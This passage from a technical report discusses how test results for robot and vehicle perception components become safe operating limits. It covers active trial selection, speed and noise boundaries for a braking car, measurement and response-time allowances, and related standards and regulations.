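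At a minute per trial, the 20 to 40 trials that active selection saves would take less than an hour of robot time per task. Fitting a map saves more, because 100 trials replace a full grid of 723 to 804, although some error remains. Active selection helps more when each trial is slow or when the team has to repeat the trials for every new version of the network.

The best combination overall was a deep ensemble with a rule that selects tests where the ensemble's predictions differ most after allowing for noise. A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained from different random starting points. One of the competitors came from an earlier paper, *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025), which chooses which robot policy to test on which task by weighing the expected information against the time it takes to switch tasks. The same trade-off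 arises with operating conditions. Changing the height of a table takes much longer than moving a block, so a rule that ignores the difference could reduce the number of trials but increase the total testing time.

None of these savings concerns a boundary. The closest evidence on boundaries from a real robot comes from an older paper, *Learning compositional models of robot skills for task and motion planning* (Wang, Garrett and colleagues, 2020), which used the straddle rule to learn when a two-armed robot can pour from a cup or scoop with a spoon. The skills were programmed motions with adjustable settings, so only the map was learned. Its axes were the object sizes and motion settings, eleven in all for pouring and nine for scooping. A pour succeeded if at least 90% of the contents reached the bowl, and a scoop if the spoon was at least 70% full.

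The robot could choose any motion setting but not an arbitrary cup size, because a cup of that size would have to be made first. Wang and colleagues therefore used simulation to compare a version of the rule that chose both objects and settings with one that drew objects at random and chose only the settings. With 100 trials, the second version was more accurate on average than both the first and fully random selection.

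They then trained maps on the real robot and tried each map's most confident choice on cups and bowls not used in training. The table leaves out choices for which the robot could not find a workable movement.

| Training trials | Successful pours | Successful scoops |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random | 24 of 26 | 8 of 9 |
| About 100 random | 23 of 25 | 11 of 14 |
| 50 random, then about 50 chosen | 28 of 28 | 13 of 14 |

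Active selection did best in both tasks, but it beat random selection by only two failures in each, which could easily be luck. Stronger support comes from a separate check on 133 pours and 81 scoops, where the map trained on actively chosen trials improved faster at telling good settings from bad ones.

The same study supports recording margins. In simulation, models fitted to the amount poured or scooped were better at classifying new trials as successes or failures than models fitted only to success or failure.

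Wang and colleagues also report that, in preliminary work, they struggled to benefit from active selection when they trained maps for the real robot on simulated data. If the simulator is wrong about which conditions matter most, active selection concentrates tests on the wrong ones. Evenly spread tests suffer less from this because their placement does not depend on where the boundary lies in simulation.

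## Turning the map into limits on where a component may be used

The 2:30 p.m. cut-off for the taxiing aircraft was easy to apply but was set too late. A sound limit has to lie inside the accepted region, and the vehicle has to stay in that region even when it measures the conditions imprecisely or reacts late.

### The accepted region as the contract's assumption

The accepted region becomes the assumption in the braking car's contract. If the speed and noise lie inside this region, the car stops in time with a probability of at least 0.99. The contract gives no guarantee for speeds and noise levels outside it.

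Other parts of the system therefore have to keep the car inside the region. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) states the general rule that two components fit together if the guarantees of the first satisfy the assumptions of the second. Here, a speed limiter could guarantee that the car never exceeds 20 m/s, and a monitor could guarantee that it detects noise above the limit within a second. The monitor can fail too, so it needs a tested contract of its own. If the conditions leave the region anyway, the system has to stop relying on the detector, for example by using another sensor, handing over to a driver or bringing the car to a halt.

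The assumption can also be a list of situations. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) write a separate guarantee for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night. They tried this on the object detector YOLOv12 with images from a large driving dataset. The detector found 65% of the people both across all the images and in clear daylight, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

Twenty-two people is a small sample, but the upper end of the 95% interval for 5 out of 22 is about 45%, well below the average. The interval treats each person as a separate trial, although several may have appeared in the same image. Herd and colleagues say that such a result would justify either restricting use in those conditions or prioritizing them in further testing. It is safer to restrict use first and lift the restriction if the new tests go well.

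### Simplifying the boundary

The boundary of the braking car's accepted region is a curve, but a driver or an assessor would rather have one limit on speed and one on noise. A box that allows speeds up to 20 m/s and noise up to 2.5 is valid at the threshold of 0.99. The satisfaction probability falls as either value rises, so its lowest value in the box is 0.9902, at the corner where both are at their limits.

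The table compares this box with two rules in which the speed limit depends on the noise. It assumes the tester knows the true boundary on a map covering speeds from 10 to 30 m/s and noise from 0 to 4.

| Rule | Top speed at noise 1 (m/s) | Top speed at noise 3 (m/s) | Share of acceptable region kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up to 20, noise up to 2.5 | 20 | not allowed | 56% |
| Speed up to 23, 21, 18 or 15 for noise up to 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 23 | 18 | 83% |
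| Speed up to 25.6 − 2.5 × noise | 23.1 | 18.1 | 95% |
| Exact boundary | 23.6 | 18.7 | 100% |

The box excludes nearly half the region, including 15 m/s at noise 3, where the car almost never fails. Even the largest valid box keeps only 59% of the region. The straight-line rule excludes only 5%. It works because this region bulges outwards, so a straight line between two points on the boundary stays inside. If the boundary curved inwards, the line would allow unacceptable conditions.

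A smaller box on the map can be more useful than the largest one. Here the largest box allows speeds up to about 18.5 m/s and noise up to 3.1, which covers 60% of the driving in the operating distribution introduced at the start. A smaller box that allows speeds up to 20 m/s and noise up to 2.5 covers 80%.

If the acceptable region has a dent or a hole, a simple shape fitted to it can include conditions that should be excluded. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, using recorded states of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They removed one region from the data and checked whether different shapes fitted to the rest would exclude it. The convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points, wrongly included 54.7% of the test points from the removed region. Their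 method places a small bump around each recorded condition and counts a new condition as inside if the combined height of the bumps there is great enough. It wrongly included 4.2% of the test points, and 0.55% once they supplied points that it had to exclude.

Their method was also cautious. When they set it to exclude about 10% of new conditions like the recorded ones, it recognised only 59% of the test points in the known domain of the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because much of each domain was missing from the recordings. The method also shows only where data exist, so an unsafe condition that occurs often in the recordings stays inside the limits, and the tester still needs a satisfaction map to remove it.

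Limits on use can also be written as rules that don't describe a shape. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a way to learn human-readable rules for when a perception component becomes untrustworthy, and to use them to monitor the component while it runs. An assessor can read the rules and object to one that makes no physical sense, which is hard to do with a fitted surface.

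A rule of any form should fit inside the conservative accepted region, not just the best estimate of that region. In the earlier example, the 95% confidence limit at 20 m/s was a noise level of 2.26, so the box would have to end there instead of at 2.5.

### Allowing for errors in measured conditions

The car has to compare its limits with its own estimate of the noise. If that estimate can be 0.3 too low, a reading of 2.5 could mean a true level of 2.8. At 20 m/s the car would then fail on about 4% of runs, four times as often as the contract allows. The limit on the reading therefore has to be lowered from 2.5 to 2.2. The conservative limit of 2.26 becomes 1.96, because its margin covers a different error and the 0.3 must also be subtracted.

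The same correction applies to the other axis. If the speedometer can read 0.5 m/s too low, the speed limit drops from 20 to 19.5. In the straight-line rule, the noise error of 0.3 lowers the speed limit by 0.75 m/s at every noise level.

A smaller allowance may be enough if the errors change at random from one run to the next. Suppose the true noise scatters around the reading with a standard deviation of 0.15, so that 0.3 is two standard deviations. Averaged over these errors, the car still meets 0.99 at 20 m/s up to a reading of 2.45. But a dirty sensor could read 0.3 too low for a whole winter, and every run in that time would be outside the region. The full allowance is right unless the tester can show that errors don't persist. Measuring the noise with something other than the camera under test also helps, since one fault could otherwise affect both the detector and the noise reading.

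With several axes, the distance to the boundary shows how much error a decision can tolerate. In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) calculated this distance for three vehicle detectors. They used software to add fog, rain, snow and darkness to 7,481 road photographs, each effect at nine intensities from 0 to 1. A detector had to reach an F-score of 0.65 over the whole set of photographs, so the map shows average detection quality rather than satisfaction probability.

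For one detector, with fog, darkness and rain all at one third, the predicted score was 0.687 and the nearest point on the boundary was 0.16 away. If the fitted boundary was right, the weather estimate could be off by up to 0.16 in any direction without changing the verdict. The boundary may be close even when the score is well above the required level, if performance falls steeply there.

Wrong estimates of the conditions also distort the map if the operator updates it with results from the field. Herd and colleagues deliberately filed some of their clear-daylight results under worse conditions. The estimated detection rate rose moderately for snowy nights, which had plenty of data, but it rose visibly for foggy dawns even when they misfiled only a few results. On their figures, misfiling 1% of the clear-daylight results would raise the measured rate in foggy dawns from 23% to about 51%.

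Their remedy is to split each result between the situations in which it may have occurred. If the car calculates an 80% chance that it was raining, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. These counts are unbiased only if the 80% is accurate.

### Conditions that change during a run

A satisfaction map describes runs under fixed conditions, but conditions can change during a run, as when a car drives into fog. If performance depends only on the current conditions, the tester can use the worst conditions reached during the run. But a sudden change may itself affect performance. At a tunnel exit, for example, a camera may do worse while it adjusts than it would in steady darkness or steady sunlight, so the map may need an axis for the rate of change.

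The system also needs time to respond. The response should begin when the reading reaches

limit − measurement error − (fastest rate of change × response time).

Suppose that the noise can rise by 0.1 per second and that handing over to a driver takes 10 seconds (both figures are invented). With a limit of 2.5 and a measurement error of 0.3, the car has to ask the driver to take over when the reading reaches 1.2. The handover time lowers that threshold by 1.0, more than three times as much as the measurement error does.

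Slowing down makes the change easier to handle. Under the straight-line rule, if the noise level rises by 0.1 per second, the speed limit falls by 0.25 m/s each second, which passengers would hardly notice. If the car reacts within a second, the allowance for response time shrinks from 1.0 to 0.1. This works only while the car can still drive sensibly at the lower speed and the noise stays within the range the map covers.

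A second contour on the map can serve as an early warning. At 20 m/s, the satisfaction probability falls to 0.999 at noise 2.12 and to 0.99 at noise 2.5, so the car could prepare to slow down at the first level and be required to leave the region by the second. Christensen and colleagues propose similar graded warning zones for their own measure, which declines smoothly with distance from the recorded conditions. The system should also wait until conditions are clearly better before it resumes, or it could switch on and off repeatedly when the noise fluctuates around the limit.

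The response carries its own risk. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites evidence that when and how a vehicle makes an emergency stop affects safety after a fault. It also describes monitors that detect an approaching limit and reduce what the vehicle does before normal operation becomes unsafe. Acting early gives the vehicle time to avoid stopping in a traffic lane.

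### What tighter limits cost

The map and the operating distribution together show what a set of limits achieves. Let w(x) be the share of use at condition x and p(x) the satisfaction probability there. Then

failure rate inside the limits = Σ w(x)(1 − p(x)) / Σ w(x),

where both sums run over the conditions inside the limits. The share of use lost is 1 − Σ w(x). The runway study used a similar sum to calculate its overall failure probability, but over the whole map.

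For the braking car and its six combinations of speed and noise, the results are as follows.

| Limits | Use lost | Failures per 1,000 runs inside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 14.9 |
| Exclude only 25 m/s at noise 3 | 0.5% | 9.9 |
| Speed up to 20 | 3% | 6.6 |
| Speed limit that depends on noise | 10% | below 0.001 |
| Speed up to 20, noise up to 2.5 | 20% | below 0.001 |

Excluding only the worst combination raises the average satisfaction probability to just above 0.99, but the car still breaks its contract at 20 m/s with noise 3 and at 25 m/s with noise 1. The box rules out twice as much use as the noise-dependent limit and is not noticeably safer.

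The failure rates in the last two rows are low because no remaining combination is near the boundary. A real car would spend some time near the boundary, especially if it slowed to the limit instead of stopping. If it slowed to the limit in the 10% of runs that the noise-dependent limit would exclude, no use would be lost and about 1 run in 1,000 would fail overall.

Requiring a satisfaction probability of 0.999 would reduce that to 1 in 10,000, but it would also lower the speed limit from 23.6 to 22.8 m/s at noise 1 and from 18.7 to 17.6 m/s at noise 3. The reduction in speed is worthwhile if the noise model is right, but with the late detections described earlier, about 2% of the runs at the stricter limit would still fail.

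*Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) measures a similar trade-off in metres. The distance over which a detector works reliably tends to shrink as visibility falls, and requiring more reliable detection shortens it further.

Pooling all the test results also makes the overall failure rate look more certain than it is, because it hides uncertainty about performance in rare situations and about how often each situation occurs. When Herd and colleagues instead combined their estimates for separate situations, the uncertainty they calculated for the overall rate was 15 to 25 times as large as when they pooled the results.

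When a limit rules out using a component, someone or something else has to take over. The limit reduces the total risk only if the replacement does better under the excluded conditions. At 20 m/s and noise 3, the car fails on 91 runs in 1,000, so a human driver would probably do better. But the box also excludes 15 m/s and noise 3, where the car fails about once in a million runs, and handing those runs to a tired driver could easily make the road more dangerous.

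### Changing the limits while the system runs

The limits can change as the vehicle's condition changes. Colwell's *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* proposes that an automated car keep a description of its ODD in software and shrink the ODD when a part fails, so that the car can respond according to what it can still do. Colwell built a version for a research vehicle at the University of Waterloo to show that the idea was workable.

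In *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, Mut, Sauter and colleagues suggest the same for a car with weakened brakes. The car would lower its top speed or keep a greater distance from other vehicles, and would stop only if it couldn't find a safe set of limits. The two-page proposal has no experiments, but the braking example shows how it would work. In that example, if the deceleration falls from 6 to 4 m/s², the speed limit at noise 2.5 falls from 20 to 16.7 m/s.

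That calculation is easy because braking distance follows a formula. No formula gives the performance of a neural network that has lost one of two cameras, so the tester would need a separate map for each kind of degraded operation. The number of maps grows quickly, and for many faults it may be more practical to stop the car.

### What standards and regulators ask of the limits

The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, an automotive standards body, requires the attributes in a machine-readable operational design domain (ODD) to be measurable and verifiable. An OpenODD definition can be restrictive, which excludes any conditions it doesn't mention, or permissive, which includes them (*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, 2025). Limits taken from a satisfaction map should be restrictive, because the map gives no information about conditions outside its axes and ranges.

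The rail specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004 covers how to describe a system's limits and how to detect when it is outside them. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), developers following it work out which sensors or data would show that a system is outside its expected conditions. In the paper's application, experts set limits on image brightness, on rotation (30 degrees either way) and on how far the inspected part may shift in the image (5 millimetres). These limits are easy to monitor, but they come from expert judgement, and a map could be used to test whether the system performs well at 30 degrees.

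For driverless vehicles in the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the manufacturer to describe the ODD and the design measures for conditions that would exceed it. The responses it lists for reaching the ODD's boundary include temporarily cutting top speed, a stopping manoeuvre and remote intervention. A speed limit that depends on the noise would count as a temporary cut in top speed.

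The global rules the UN forum approved in June are not yet fully in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than one fifth of the contracting parties object. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, the original versions don't address a taxonomy for describing ODDs. Manufacturers may therefore describe similar limits in different terms, which would make their maps hard to compare.

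EASA's first formal proposal on AI in aviation is generic. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. Christensen and colleagues note that EASA also requires continuous safety assessment. An operator could meet part of that requirement by comparing failures in service with the map's predictions.

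### The case for performance-based limits

Limits based on general descriptions of the weather treat all detectors alike, although their weaknesses differ. In the study by Li and colleagues, the three detectors met the requirement at 3,007, 2,266 and 489 of the 4,201 weather settings. A common limit that was safe for all three could cover at most 489 settings, so the best detector would lose at least 84% of its usable settings. A limit set for the best detector would allow the weakest to be used at more than 2,500 settings where it fails the requirement.

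The developers also could not have guessed the limits from performance in clear weather. The detector that scored highest on the unedited photographs was the only one of the three to miss the requirement in full darkness with fog at half strength.

### Objections

The vehicle may not be able to measure the condition that matters. The European text of the rules for driver assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, allows for the possibility that a system may not recognise certain environmental conditions and relies on the driver to stay in control, but a driverless car has no driver as a backup. The tester can replace the condition with something measurable, such as image contrast instead of fog density, or assume the worst value throughout. Assuming the worst value lowered the braking car's limit to 15.7 m/s.

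A substitute has to match what affects the component. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) warns that the limits of the whole system can differ from the limits of the data that a learned component can handle. An aircraft could be flying in permitted weather while its camera produces images unlike any the developers tested the network on.

Another objection is that real environments have too many parameters. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation. Each extra axis requires more testing, and Li and colleagues varied at most three weather effects at a time. A map can't fully answer this objection, since it averages over everything that isn't an axis. It can still improve on an untested limit, as long as the manufacturer doesn't present the map as a description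 of the whole environment.

A related problem is that limits are most likely to miss failing conditions when a component has very few of them. Li and colleagues' stopping rule ended the search after about 69 of 729 settings on average, and 188 of 190 searches had met their accuracy targets by then. The other two each missed one failing setting, out of six in one search and thirteen in the other.

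The most serious objection is that a map describes only the tested version of a component, in the places where it was tested. When Li and colleagues used one detector's map to judge another, the share of wrong verdicts rose from 0.95% to 34.5%. Adjusting a shared map up or down for each detector still left 12.3% of verdicts wrong, or 5.2% with three times as many tests. The detectors were three different designs, so a retrained version of the same network would probably differ less, but nobody can know how much less without new tests.

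The maps are also difficult to extend to new places. For new photographs from a familiar drive, Li and colleagues predicted the verdict correctly for 78% of weather settings without any tests on the new photograph, and for 82% after four tests. Even then, they wrongly passed 16% of the settings at which the detector failed, far too many for a safety limit. They did not establish whether the maps would be accurate in real weather on a new route.

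This conflicts with ASAM's requirement that an ODD definition remain valid for the vehicle's whole lifetime. The manufacturer could reconcile the two by keeping the same axes and format for life but tying the numbers to a software version. After an update, it could draw 299 fresh random runs from the old accepted region and add tests along its edge, where a small loss of performance would matter first. If the new version fails either check, the old limits no longer apply and the manufacturer has to rebuild the map.

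A component's surroundings can change even when its software doesn't. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes that a monitor for unfamiliar data be able to trigger retraining and revision of the safety case, including the ODD. Such a monitor can detect that camera images no longer resemble the test images, but checking whether the component still meets its contract requires new runs.
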